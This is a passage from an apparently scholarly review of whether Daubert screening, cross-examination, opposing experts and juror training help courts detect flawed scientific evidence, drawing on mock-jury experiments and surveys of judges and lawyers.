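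A specific objection was also much more informative than a general one. Ten lawyers made the general objection that the test was not valid, and they were spread across all three versions. Austin suggests that judges should pay attention when a lawyer identifies a particular threat to validity. That seems right for this case, but the harassment case is less encouraging because so few lawyers named the right flaw.

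Researchers could ask jurors to write questions too. The average ratings in the experiments on jurors described so far could easily have hidden a minority who saw the flaw, and written questions might reveal such jurors.

#### The judges

Chorn and Kovera gave the same case to 111 judges. The quality of the testing did not significantly affect the judges' decisions about admitting the evidence or their ratings of it. Judges may still be as sensitive to reliability as lawyers. If the three groups were equal in size, the experiment had about a one in three chance of missing a reaction to the less reliable test as strong as the lawyers'.

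Chorn and Kovera report that these judges, unlike the Florida judges, admitted the flawed evidence at high rates. Courts are used to intelligence tests, and a judge may find a psychologist's assessment of one child easier to accept than an experiment about advertisements and harassment. Judges' strictness therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of evidence, but neither group clearly separated good work from bad. When the researchers invited these judges to write questions for the expert, a small proportion wrote questions that would have brought out the test's reliability or validity. As with the lawyers, a few individuals could probably have caught problems that the group's decisions did not reflect.

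### Whether training would help

The lawyers in Austin's study rated lawyers (4.48 on a seven-point scale) and judges (4.34) as better than jurors (3.18) at identifying flaws in research. Few had much training to justify this view. About 18% had studied a science or had graduate training in scientific method. Another 12 lawyers had taken professional courses on scientific evidence, but 10 of them had taken a course about DNA. Such a course may help a lawyer challenge a laboratory's work, but it probably won't teach her to check how an experiment was run, including who interviewed the participants.

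Judges may also overrate themselves. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019), a law review article, accepts that federal judges are probably more intelligent and better educated than most people, but says the belief that they reason better is exaggerated at best. It argues that judges who do not see that they need technical advice fail to appoint independent experts, though the rules let them. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), Justice Stephen Breyer had encouraged judges to use that power.

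Some evidence on training comes from forensic science. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a national survey of judges by Garrett, Gardner, Murphy and Grimes. The judges considered DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but much less than lay people and lawyers did. Judges seem to have an advantage here, although knowing a method's reputation is easier than finding a flaw in an unfamiliar study.

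In the survey summarized in the abstract *Judges and forensic science education*, judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded more forensic evidence. But the abstract reports no association between training and how reliable judges thought the methods were. Training may have made judges stricter without making them better at telling strong methods from weak ones. The survey can't settle this, because judges who already distrusted forensic evidence may have sought out more training, and because it relied on judges' own accounts of their past rulings. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2025) still describes the effectiveness of additional training as unknown.

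Researchers could test whether training helps by randomly assigning judges to a course on research design or one on another subject, and later asking them to rule on sound and flawed studies. Kovera and McAuliff's results suggest that the research design course should cover each flaw separately, since the trained judges in Florida did better only with confounds.

### The 2023 change to the federal rule

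Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, requires an expert to have enough facts or data, to use reliable methods and to apply them reliably to the case. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 made explicit that the side offering the expert must show the judge that each requirement is "more likely than not" met. It also changed the final requirement, so that the judge now asks whether the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of the methods. Even an expert whose methods are sound should therefore not claim more than they support. The amendment did not add any scientific criteria.

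Many judges had left jurors to weigh doubts about an expert's data or how she had applied her methods. The committee that drafted the amendment said this was a mistake and that judges had to resolve such doubts before admitting the testimony. The amendment gives judges less room to admit a study they doubt and rely on cross-examination to expose its problems.

The amended rule should help most when a judge has noticed a flaw but would have left it to the jury. Suppose she sees that each group of men in the harassment study had its own interviewer, and thinks this probably explains the result. Under the amended rule, she should exclude the study unless the plaintiff persuades her otherwise. A judge who does not notice the problem will probably find the study reliable under either wording.

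The amendment could also make judges stricter about all expert evidence, which would keep some flawed studies from jurors but also sound ones. Comparing admission rates before and after 2023 cannot show whether judges became stricter overall or better at screening. An experiment could test this by giving judges either the old or the new wording, along with either a sound or a flawed study.

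## Whether cross-examination exposes the flaw

When a judge admits a flawed study, the other side's lawyer is usually the first person with a chance to expose it. The Supreme Court put "vigorous cross-examination" first among the safeguards it listed in *Daubert*, and justices have repeatedly quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Lawyers are nearly as confident. The 95 lawyers in Austin's survey gave cross-examination an average of 5.62 on a seven-point scale for revealing whether expert testimony is reliable and valid, and gave opposing experts 5.36.

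For cross-examination to protect jurors from a flawed study, four things have to be true:

1. The lawyer sees the flaw.
2. She asks the expert about it.
3. The jurors understand from the exchange why it matters.
4. They lower their estimate of the flawed study, but would not have lowered it for a sound one.

Cross-examination is useful against witnesses who contradict themselves. In an experiment by Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), mock jurors convicted less often when questioning exposed an eyewitness's inconsistencies about the culprit than when it exposed inconsistencies about the scene. But an expert who ran a confounded study may answer every question honestly and consistently. Her manner won't reveal the confound, so the lawyer has to know about it already to ask about it.

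### Whether lawyers ask the right questions

Many lawyers do not raise the flaw. Only about one in forty of the employment lawyers who objected to the harassment study named the right flaw, and only a third of the lawyers who read about the nonblind intelligence test asked about the tester's expectations.

Lawyers' training may be part of the reason cross-examination can miss a study's flaws. Austin notes that trial manuals tell lawyers to get helpful admissions from opposing witnesses and to discredit them. Asking about an expert's fee is a way to discredit the expert that requires no knowledge of research methods. Even a lawyer who sees a flaw may keep quiet about it, because the expert might have a good answer that the lawyer cannot challenge.

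In experiments on jurors, psychologists, not lawyers, write the cross-examination questions, so the results show what good questioning can achieve rather than what jurors usually hear. Suppose good questioning lowers the average rating of a flawed study by 0.6 standard deviations. If only a third of lawyers ask such questions, the average drop across all trials with that flaw will be 0.2 standard deviations.

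### Questions about a missing control group

*Cross Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015) provides the main evidence that good questioning can work. Undergraduates acted as jurors in a trial where an expert testified about the reliability of eyewitness identifications. The expert's research either had a control group or lacked one.

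Some of the students heard an extensive, scientifically informed cross-examination. It covered what a valid study needs and whether the expert's own experiment met each requirement. The others heard a lawyer attack only the expert's credentials. In the harassment case, an informed lawyer might ask the psychologist whether any of the men had seen ordinary advertisements and, if none had, how she knew that the sexualised ones had changed anyone's behaviour.

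Students who heard the informed questions rated the study with a control group as more valid than the one without. Austin's dissertation gives two conflicting accounts of the students who heard only the attack on credentials. In one, they rated both studies highly. In the other, they also rated the study without a control group lower, but by a smaller margin than the students who heard the informed questions.

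The accounts differ on whether the students needed help to see the flaw, but in both, informed questioning widened the gap between the ratings of the sound and flawed studies. This suggests that it made the students more sensitive to the flaw rather than more sceptical of the studies overall.

The cross-examination questions did not change verdicts or ratings of the strength of the evidence. The unchanged ratings are more worrying, because even a careful juror might discount one study without changing her verdict. The ratings should have changed at least a little, unless the expert's research was only a small part of the case.

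Austin also cautions that psychology undergraduates may have had some training in research methods, and that the questions might not work as well on more representative jurors. Students who had already heard of control groups may have needed only a reminder.

Kovera's overview *Expert Evidence*, on her laboratory's website, lists no work later than 2011 and says that cross-examination did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws. But her later article for the Association for Psychological Science says that it sometimes does, and cites the 2015 experiment as the example.

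### Why informed questions failed with other flaws

In Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert's 1999 experiment, scientifically informed questions did not help jurors recognise poor construct validity. In Chorn and Kovera's 2019 experiment, they also did not help jurors evaluate a nonblind or less reliable intelligence test.

The type of flaw probably explains part of the difference. Jurors often give lower ratings to a study without a control group even without help, so a lawyer who asks about the missing group is raising a problem they already partly understand. In the article that Palo Alto University summarises, Chorn and Kovera count two studies in which cross-examination taught jurors about a flaw, and in both the flaw was a missing control group.

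Another possible explanation is how much jurors could learn from the questions. Kovera and colleagues suspected that their 1999 questions had failed because they never linked the methodological rule to the expert's own study. The 2015 questions made that link and worked. The 2019 questions also made it, and explained what it means for a test to give consistent results across occasions, examiners and items, but they failed. Making the link may be necessary, but it was not enough to expose the flaws tested in 2019.

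The 2019 questions may still have left jurors with too much to work out. According to Austin, the expert gave reliability coefficients of 0.70 to 0.76 for the less reliable test, and most jurors could later pick out the right range. But jurors would have had to convert those coefficients into a margin of error around the boy's score themselves.

The expert admitted when questioned that her expectations might have made the test invalid, which should have made the lawyer's job easy. Few real experts are likely to concede so much. Her frankness may have offset the admission by making jurors trust her more, but Austin's figures only partly support this. Jurors trusted her least when her testing was nonblind. They trusted her most when she called her test's reliability average, though not significantly more than when she called it excellent.

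#### Signs that jurors noticed the nonblind testing

Austin reports several other measures for the same 192 jurors. The expert testified for the school board, so a juror who saw a flaw in her testing should have been more likely to find the board negligent.

| Average response | High reliability, blind | High reliability, nonblind | Lower reliability, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality of the testing, out of 7 | 4.52 | 4.20 | 4.64 |
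| Trustworthiness of the expert, out of 7 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5.18 |
| Agreement that cross-examination damaged her credibility, out of 7 | 3.48 | 4.23 | 3.00 |
| Estimated probability that the board was negligent | 53% | 63% | 52% |

Jurors seemed to think less of the nonblind testing than of the sound version on all four measures, but the difference was clear only on the question about damage to the expert's credibility. The measures also overlap, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. Still, calling jurors "insensitive" to this flaw seems too strong. The word better fits their response to the less reliable test, because they rated that test slightly higher than the sound one.

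These figures do not show that the informed questions helped. The differences between the versions were similar whether jurors heard informed questions or only the usual ones about the expert's fee, honesty and past mistakes. Jurors had already heard in her main testimony that she tested only children whom the school thought might need remedial classes. Some may have seen the problem then, so the explanation under cross-examination may have added little.

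#### Too few jurors to detect a modest improvement

The 2019 experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit from informed questions. If informed questions widened the gap between ratings of the sound and nonblind testing by half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 500 jurors, split equally into four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Jurors also watched the trial in groups of 2 to 15, and Austin assigned whole groups, rather than individuals, to each version. If the groups averaged eight people, about 24 groups would have been spread across the nine combinations of testing and questioning. A single group that was restless or laughed at the expert could have noticeably affected the average for its version.

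The verdicts are even less informative about cross-examination, because they did not differ significantly between jurors who heard the expert and jurors who did not. Overall, 55% of jurors found the board liable. If her testimony hardly affected the verdict, better questions about it could not have had much effect either.

#### Whether it matters who asks

Jurors might pay more attention to a lively exchange between opponents than to questions from a judge. Brekke and colleagues (1991) found that deliberating jurors remembered more of the testimony when lawyers questioned an expert hired by one side than when a judge questioned one appointed by the court. But jurors in the 2019 experiment were no better at judging the testing after a lawyer's informed questions than after a judge's. Austin and Kovera (2015) also found that the procedure for presenting the expert did not help jurors evaluate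 the research, though only 71% of participants had noticed who hired the expert.

### Questions that only raise doubt

Lawyers can damage an expert's credibility without exposing anything wrong with her research. Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) gave students a rape trial in which the cross-examination of either the victim or a psychological expert began with an attack on that witness's credibility. The witness admitted the accusation, denied it, or did not have to answer because the prosecutor objected and the lawyer withdrew the question. The attack lowered the expert's credibility in all three cases, but it never lowered the victim's.

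The accusation therefore hurt the expert even though she denied it. A lawyer could use the same tactic against an expert whose study was sound, and it would not make jurors better at judging studies. Its success also gives lawyers a reason to prefer personal attacks to questions about method, which are harder to prepare.

Krauss and Sales (2001) studied testimony about whether a person would be dangerous in future. Mock jurors rated both the danger and the expert lower after questions about the content and reliability of the testimony than after an attack on the expert's general credibility. But the study did not compare stronger and weaker testimony, so the jurors may have understood a real weakness, or they may have become doubtful because the questions sounded technical.

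Salerno and McCauley (2009) came closer to testing this. According to the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), 55 college students listened to a civil trial with two opposing experts, and half of the students heard both experts cross-examined. The plaintiff's expert had done sound research. The defence expert's study lacked a proper control condition, had too few participants, and had not been peer-reviewed or published.

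Students who heard the cross-examination found the defence expert less credible and the defendant more to blame, as they should have if they had understood the criticism. But the lawyers questioned the weak expert about his methods and the strong expert only about credibility. As Austin points out, the experiment therefore cannot show how questions about method would have affected the strong expert's credibility. If they had lowered it just as much, the students would only have become more sceptical, not better at recognising the flaw.

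### Forensic examiners under cross-examination

The same distinction matters in experiments on forensic experts, who often testify that a trace from a crime scene matches the defendant. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) tested questions about two weaknesses in such testimony. The examiner may have relied on subjective judgment, and may have known facts about the case that were irrelevant to the analysis, such as the suspect's criminal record. Knowing about the record may make the examiner more likely to see a match, which is a form of experimenter bias.

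Thompson and Scurich recruited jurors at a county courthouse. The main prosecution witness in their hypothetical case was a forensic odontologist, a dentist who analyses evidence such as bite marks. Jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict when he admitted either that his interpretation was subjective or that he had seen potentially biasing information.

This seems to conflict with Chorn and Kovera's result, since both experts admitted to something that could have biased their work, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Thompson and Scurich compared jurors who heard about the odontologist's exposure with jurors who did not. In the intelligence-test trial, every juror heard which children the psychologist had tested, whatever the lawyer asked. The odontologist was also the key witness, so doubts about him could more easily affect the verdict.

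The drop in convictions shows that jurors use such information when a lawyer brings it out. It does not by itself show that they can tell a biased examination from an unbiased one, because a question about bias might hurt any examiner's credibility. Thompson and Scurich argue that examiners can protect themselves by working under procedures that hide irrelevant information from them. If a blinded examiner keeps his credibility under the same questioning, jurors are responding to how he did his work and not just to the word "bias".

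*Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) provides better evidence that cross-examination helps jurors distinguish strong evidence from weak. The study concerned blind proficiency testing, in which a laboratory gives examiners samples with known answers without telling them they are being tested. When an examiner had performed poorly on such tests, cross-examination significantly reduced both guilty votes and ratings of the examiner.

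If jurors are sensitive to proficiency, questioning should cause a larger drop for poor performers than for good ones. Researchers have to compare the two drops directly to establish this. If the difference holds up, proficiency results would be easier for jurors to use than most criticisms of a study's design. A juror who hears that an examiner is often wrong does not have to work out how a hidden difference between groups, or an interviewer's expectations, might have produced the result.

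## Whether an opposing expert helps

A lawyer who wants jurors to notice a confound has to reveal it by questioning the person who ran the study. An opposing expert, such as one called by the employer in the harassment case, can explain the flaw directly and describe how a better study would have avoided it.

An opposing expert is also more likely than a lawyer to notice the flaw. Few of the lawyers who read about the harassment study named the right flaw, but Kovera reports that experts do identify flaws when asked to testify against flawed research.

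When an opposing expert testifies, jurors hear two specialists, each paid by one side, contradict each other on a subject that few jurors have studied. Jurors may follow the criticism, or they may decide that experts will say anything for a fee.

### A second expert in a child abuse trial

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this with a written trial about child sexual abuse, in which the defence called an expert on children's suggestibility. Depending on the version, the expert's study was sound, lacked a control group, or contained a confound: he had not counterbalanced the interview items, so differences between them could have explained the result. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who did not discuss the study's methods, or an expert who did.

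Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert. It made no difference whether that expert discussed the methods, or whether the defence study was sound. Austin interprets this as scepticism without sensitivity, meaning that jurors gave the defence expert less weight but did not get better at telling good research from bad.

Jurors showed one hint of sensitivity to flaws in the research. Only those who heard the methods criticised thought less of the defence evidence when it lacked a control group. Later summaries differ on whether these jurors gave lower ratings to the study's quality or to the expert's credibility, but all report that the difference was only marginally significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 5% and 10% of the time.

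Researchers can easily miss sensitivity in an experiment large enough to detect scepticism, because detecting sensitivity takes about four times as many jurors. If each effect were 0.3 standard deviations, a simple experiment would need about 350 jurors for an 80% chance of detecting scepticism and about 1,400 for the same chance of detecting sensitivity.

The jurors, who were community members taking part online, may not have read the trial very closely either. Levett and Kovera had also tried to vary how credible the defence expert seemed. Students in a pilot test noticed the difference but the community members did not, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

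The verdicts alone do not show that jurors doubted both experts. Convictions would rise if jurors dismissed both, but also if they believed the prosecution's expert, who argued against the defence's. A version of the trial with no experts would help to separate these explanations, because jurors who dismissed both experts should convict about as often as jurors who heard neither.

### Why disagreement makes jurors doubt both experts

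Levett and Kovera investigated the reason in a second article, published in 2009. Jury-eligible adults watched a sexual harassment trial in which the plaintiff's expert described a study with or without a control group. The defence again called either no expert, an expert who ignored the study's methods, or an expert who criticised them. When the defence called an expert, jurors rated the plaintiff's expert as less competent and less qualified, and the defendant as less liable.

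The disagreement itself seems to have caused much of the doubt. Kovera, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, explains that the second expert led jurors to question whether scientists generally accepted the research, and so to doubt what both experts told them. On her laboratory's website, Kovera adds that the belief that experts are "hired guns" also contributed to the effect. In *Juries, Witnesses, and Persuasion*, Valez, Neal and Kovera (2016) write that jurors take the disagreement as a sign that both experts are biased, instead of comparing what the two say.

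This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured jurors' beliefs about whether other scientists accepted the research rather than assigning those beliefs. Some jurors may therefore have decided against the plaintiff's expert first and only then said that other scientists rejected her work. Researchers could test the explanation by telling some jurors that a survey had found wide agreement with the research. If doubts about acceptance cause the scepticism, an opposing expert should increase it less among those jurors.

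A disagreement between two hired experts is very weak evidence about what researchers in a field think, because each side chooses its own expert. Suppose 95% of researchers accept a finding. A lawyer who approached 45 of them at random would still have about a 90% chance of meeting at least one who rejects it. The jury would then see one expert on each side, as it would if the field were evenly split.

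The 2009 experiment also produced better evidence of sensitivity. When the defence expert criticised the methods, jurors rated the study with a control group as more valid than the one without, and the psychologist who ran it as more competent. But the criticism did not affect their verdicts or how likely they thought it was that the plaintiff had faced a hostile workplace. Austin and Kovera found much the same with informed cross-examination. The flaw there was also a missing control group, and jurors often rate studies with that flaw lower without help. Neither of Levett and Kovera's experiments provides evidence that an ordinary opposing expert helps jurors notice a confound.

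Levett's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (2005), also reports a sexual harassment experiment, probably the one in the 2009 article. She then used a murder trial to test several changes to the safeguard that were meant to correct for the influence of jurors' attitudes and of how experts present their credentials. She concluded that the changes might have potential but needed more research.

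#### Other trials with two experts

Experiments on eyewitness cases raise similar doubts about whether an opposing expert helps. In one that Austin attributes to Cutler and Penrod (1995), a single defence expert made jurors more sensitive to how good a view the witness had and how fairly the police had run the identification. When the prosecution called an expert to point out the limits of eyewitness research, jurors became less sensitive to those conditions and more sceptical of the identification. This finding is uncertain because, according to an earlier account of such experiments, opposing experts produced the largest gains in both sensitivity and scepticism. Devenport and Cutler (2004) found that a second expert lowered jurors' opinion of both the first expert and psychology as a science.

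A second expert does not always cancel the first one's effect. Raitz and colleagues (1990) gave community members an age discrimination case and found that they awarded more in damages when the plaintiff called an expert. Awards stayed about the same when the defendant also called one. Greene and colleagues (1999) also found that a second expert left damages unchanged in such a case, though jurors then thought the plaintiff's expert less credible. Perhaps jurors who need a figure for damages start from the first expert's, even when they trust that expert less.

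### How jurors can doubt more without deciding better

Suppose 200 trials differ only in the study that the plaintiff's expert describes, which is sound in 100 of them and flawed in the other 100. For simplicity, suppose too that the plaintiff deserves to win only if the study is sound. The table gives invented results for three situations.

| Defence expert | Plaintiff wins, sound study | Plaintiff wins, flawed study | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
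|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Makes jurors doubt every study | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Makes jurors see the flaw | 70 | 40 | 130 |

Without a defence expert, jurors decide correctly in 70 of the trials with a sound study and 30 of those with a flawed one. An expert who makes them doubt every study prevents 20 wrong verdicts for the plaintiff but causes 20 wrong verdicts for the defendant, so half the verdicts are still wrong. Accuracy improves when jurors doubt only the flawed studies.

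### Showing jurors the flaw

Jones and Kovera (2015) found that an opposing expert was more useful when the expert used a visual aid to show jurors each flaw in the other expert's research and how it undermined his conclusions. According to Valez and colleagues, this helped jurors weigh the two experts' evidence instead of treating the disagreement as a reason to distrust both. Kovera, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, describes it as the exception to her finding that opposing experts do not help jurors make better-informed decisions. Neither account gives the size of the effect or distinguishes ratings from verdicts. That distinction matters because the 2009 criticism changed only ratings.

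For the confounded harassment study, such a demonstration might be a chart with a column for each group of men and rows for the advertisements they saw and the woman who interviewed them. The columns would differ in both rows, so jurors could see that either difference might explain the result. A second chart could show each woman interviewing half of each group, so that the groups differed only in the advertisements they saw.

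An opposing expert's criticism of a study could fail if the expert doesn't link it to the facts of the case. Valez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a child who said she had been abused testified either calmly or in a confused and emotional way. An expert told jurors that real victims tend to be emotional and uncertain, but jurors still believed the calm child more. Repeating the research summary did not help. Jurors found the emotional child more credible only when the expert linked the research to the facts of the case. Kovera and colleagues suspected that their 1999 cross-examination failed because it lacked such a link.

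Pictures can also persuade jurors for the wrong reasons. Hafdahl gave 408 people a criminal case with brain-scan evidence, shown either as an image of the brain or as a graph. When two experts testified, participants were more punitive if the prosecution had the image and less punitive if the defence had it. A lawyer could therefore use an impressive visual to attack a sound study as well as a flawed one. Before courts rely on demonstrations, researchers should test whether jurors still trust a sound study when an expert uses a demonstration to criticise it unfairly.

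An opposing expert may also help more when a lawyer asks good questions. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors heard a strong expert and a weak one on opposite sides, and were more sensitive to the difference when cross-examination highlighted the flaws in the weak expert's research.

### Rebuttal experts in forensic cases

In a criminal trial, the opposing expert often works for the defence and challenges a forensic match. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, compared three such rebuttals in a robbery case with 1,716 jury-eligible adults. Some participants heard no fingerprint evidence and some heard only the prosecution's fingerprint expert. The rest also heard a defence expert, who did one of three things:

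- explained that comparing fingerprints is subjective and carries a general risk of error;
- testified that the print in this case was too poor to support any conclusion;
- testified that the print could not have come from the defendant.

Participants had said beforehand whether they thought it worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. The table is based on figures in CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), and its last two columns leave out participants who thought the two errors equally bad.

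| Evidence | Voted to convict | Average estimated chance of guilt, false convictions worse | Average estimated chance of guilt, false acquittals worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% | 49% | 47% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | 73% | 81% |
| General risk of error | 58% | 60% | 73% |
| Print too poor | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Defendant excluded | 32% | 48% | 52% |

All three rebuttals reduced convictions. Even the smallest drop, 18 points, is very unlikely to be due to chance with roughly 340 people in each group. The fingerprint evidence had raised convictions by 52 points. The general rebuttal removed about a third of that increase, the expert who called the print too poor removed nearly three-quarters, and the expert who excluded the defendant removed about 85%.

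Even when two fingerprint experts reached opposite conclusions, 32% of jurors voted to convict, compared with 24% of those who heard no fingerprint evidence. If jurors had trusted the experts equally, their testimony should roughly have cancelled out. The eight-point gap suggests that some jurors gave the prosecution's expert more weight, although it is only modestly larger than chance would often produce.

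The two most effective rebuttals gave jurors new evidence about the print itself, whereas the weakest concerned fingerprint comparison in general. These rebuttals are hard to compare with criticism of a psychologist's study, because the critic of a study usually has no second result to offer. A critic who had repeated the advertisement experiment with the interviewers properly assigned, and found no effect, would be much more like the defence's fingerprint expert.

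Mitchell and Garrett's experiment shows that rebuttals can persuade jurors. It doesn't show whether they make jurors better at telling strong evidence from weak, because the quality of the prosecution's evidence did not vary. A mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants has the same limitation. More jurors acquitted when a defence expert explained the limits of invalid testimony about hair comparison.

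CSAFE suggests that rebuttal testimony may be more effective and reliable than cross-examination. In another CSAFE article, Mitchell says that challenging the assumption that forensic evidence is nearly infallible can change jurors' attitudes more lastingly than limiting how an examiner words the conclusion. Comparing rebuttal with cross-examination directly would require a group that heard the prosecution's expert answer informed questions but heard no opposing expert.

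### Experts who testify together

If disagreement between experts makes jurors distrust them, a court could try to show how much the experts agree on. Some courts in Australia and Canada use concurrent testimony, or "hot tubbing". As Kovera describes it, the two sides' experts first work together without their lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and differ. At trial, the judge announces the points of agreement. The experts then testify together on the rest, question each other, and answer questions from the judge and the lawyers.

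In the harassment case, both experts might agree that the two groups of men had different interviewers and disagree only about how much that mattered. Jurors could then accept the difference as fact and concentrate on its effect on the results. They would also hear that the experts agreed on most of the other research, which should make it harder to conclude that experts in the field agree on nothing.

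But the discussion that jurors watch covers only the disagreements. If jurors remember it better than the judge's list of agreed points, concurrent testimony could make them more sceptical than the usual procedure does. Kovera has described three studies on whether concurrent testimony reduces experts' bias towards the side that hired them, improves jurors' decisions and changes how lawyers choose experts. At the time, her laboratory had finished collecting the data but she had not yet analysed the results.

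### Whether general doubt is worth having

Opposing experts might still be useful even if they mostly cause general doubt, because much of the expert evidence that lawyers challenge may be weak. In the invented trials, general doubt left accuracy unchanged only because half the studies were flawed. If 80% were flawed, the same 20-point drop in verdicts for the plaintiff would raise accuracy from 38% to 50%, but if only 20% were flawed, it would lower accuracy from 62% to 50%.

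Even with equal numbers of sound and flawed studies, doubt could help if opposing experts testified mainly against the flawed ones. Suppose they testified against 90% of the flawed studies and 30% of the sound ones. Jurors who became equally sceptical whenever an expert testified would still reach correct verdicts in 56% of the trials instead of 50%, because most of their doubt would fall on flawed studies. Experts might be divided this way, since an honest expert may refuse to attack sound research. But most of the employment lawyers in Kovera's research would have tried to exclude the harassment study whatever its quality, and such a lawyer will keep looking until some expert agrees to testify. Some parties also cannot afford an expert, however weak the evidence against them.

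The effect of jurors' scepticism also depends on which side it hurts. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the right verdict again depends on the disputed evidence, general doubt about a prosecution expert does more good than harm when more than about 9% of such evidence is flawed. For a defence expert, the figure is about 91%, because dismissing a sound study may help to convict an innocent person.

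There is some reason to think prosecution forensic evidence could exceed its 9% threshold. Researchers examined trials of people later exonerated by DNA evidence and found that prosecution forensic analysts had given invalid testimony in 82 of them, or 60%. That figure overstates the problem in ordinary trials, since bad evidence may have helped cause those wrongful convictions, but the true rate could be far lower and still be above 9%.

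The case for general doubt is much weaker in Levett and Kovera's child abuse trial. Jurors there discounted the defence's expert and convicted more often as a result, even when his study was sound.

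## Whether instruction, training and deliberation help

The third safeguard in *Daubert* is the judge's instruction on the burden of proof. In most civil cases, the judge tells jurors to find for the plaintiff only if her claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, they must find guilt proven beyond a reasonable doubt. These instructions set how sure jurors must be, but don't help them decide whether a study with two interviewers is worse than a study with one.

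Suppose jurors in the harassment case estimate how likely it is that the plaintiff is right. Their estimates average 60% after a sound study and 55% after a confounded one, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table shows how many would find for her under the ordinary standard, and under a stricter one that they take to mean 70%. In the last row, they have also learned to recognise the confound, which lowers their average estimate after the confounded study to 40%. All the figures are invented.

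| What jurors hear | Find for the plaintiff, sound study | Find for the plaintiff, confounded study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard | 75% | 63% |
| Stricter standard | 25% | 16% |
| Ordinary standard and a lesson on confounds | 75% | 25% |

The stricter standard only raises the threshold for a plaintiff's verdict, so the plaintiff loses more often whether the study is sound or confounded. It doesn't move jurors' estimates for the two studies further apart. The lesson helps jurors tell a sound study from a confounded one, because it lowers estimates only among those who heard the confounded study. If half the studies are sound and the plaintiff should win only with a sound one, 56% of verdicts are correct under the ordinary standard, 55% under the stricter one and 75% after the lesson.

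The burden of proof also stays with the same party regardless of who presents the flawed study. In McAuliff and Duckworth's abuse trial, the defence presented it, so a firmer instruction on reasonable doubt would probably have led to more acquittals and helped the side with the weak evidence. There are good reasons to protect defendants in this way, but they are unrelated to the quality of the study.

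### Instructions and summaries

A judge can also instruct jurors about the evidence itself. New Jersey's eyewitness instruction did this, but it made jurors more sceptical without making them better at telling strong evidence from weak.

McCowan, Neal and colleagues tested a judge's instructions on scientific evidence in a civil trial about a head injury in a bar. The 469 participants knew that liability was already settled and only had to decide on damages. A court-appointed neuroscientist described brain-scan data that were either strong, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 90 to 10, or weak, with a ratio of 50 to 50. Some participants also received the "gist", a plain statement that the data's quality was "fairly high" or "about average", with a graph. Others received conventional instructions from the judge, and a third group received neither.

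Participants rated the strong data slightly higher (7.44 against 7.06), a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but found the neuroscientist equally credible either way. Neither the gist nor the instructions clearly helped them award damages that reflected the quality of the data. Those who heard the judge's instructions awarded more when the data were weak, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though this result was barely significant and may be due to chance. The experiment also concerned noisy data rather than a badly designed study, and neither kind of help taught participants how to evaluate a design.

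### Short training in research design

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett's work on the law of large numbers suggests that such teaching can be brief. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) describes their two kinds of training. In "rule training", people read a description of the law. In "example training", they worked through three sample problems and then read an explanation of each. People who received both improved most.

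A lesson on confounds could start with the rule that two groups should differ only in the thing being tested, then illustrate it with a gardener who fertilised only the tomatoes on the sunny side of the house. But confounds may take longer to teach than the law of large numbers, which people already partly understand.

Schweitzer and Saks used the same approach to teach mock jurors about causation. According to Hans and Saks, earlier attempts to do this had failed. The new training was brief and did not refer to the case. It covered three requirements for concluding that one thing caused another:

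- Temporal precedence: the cause came before the effect.
- Covariation: the effect varies with the cause, for example by being more common among people exposed to a chemical than among people who were not.
- Nonspuriousness: nothing else explains the link.

A study without a control group cannot establish covariation, because it has no unexposed people to compare. Confounds and experimenter bias both threaten nonspuriousness.

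The jurors then watched a video of a trial about whether a company's product had caused lung disease. An expert described either a properly designed experiment or one that failed one of the requirements. Untrained jurors could not tell the sound experiment from any of the flawed ones. Trained jurors judged the quality of the research better, and their verdicts reflected this.

This result is more encouraging than those for cross-examination and opposing experts, which sometimes improved jurors' ratings of a study without changing their verdicts. The choice of case may partly explain the difference. The experiment was the critical evidence on whether the product caused the disease, so a juror who rejected it had little reason to find for the plaintiff. In an eyewitness or harassment trial, jurors have other evidence to consider.

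Hans and Saks do not say how large the improvement was, and Saks helped run the experiment. Jurors who have just learned three requirements may guess that they are supposed to apply them. In a real trial, the expert might testify days after the training. The training also did not cover measurement reliability or construct validity, which jurors have found at least as difficult.

Unlike the other safeguards, general training does not require anyone to notice the flaw beforehand. A judge could give every jury the same lesson before trial. Hans and Saks know of no jurisdiction that routinely gives jurors tutorials on scientific evidence.

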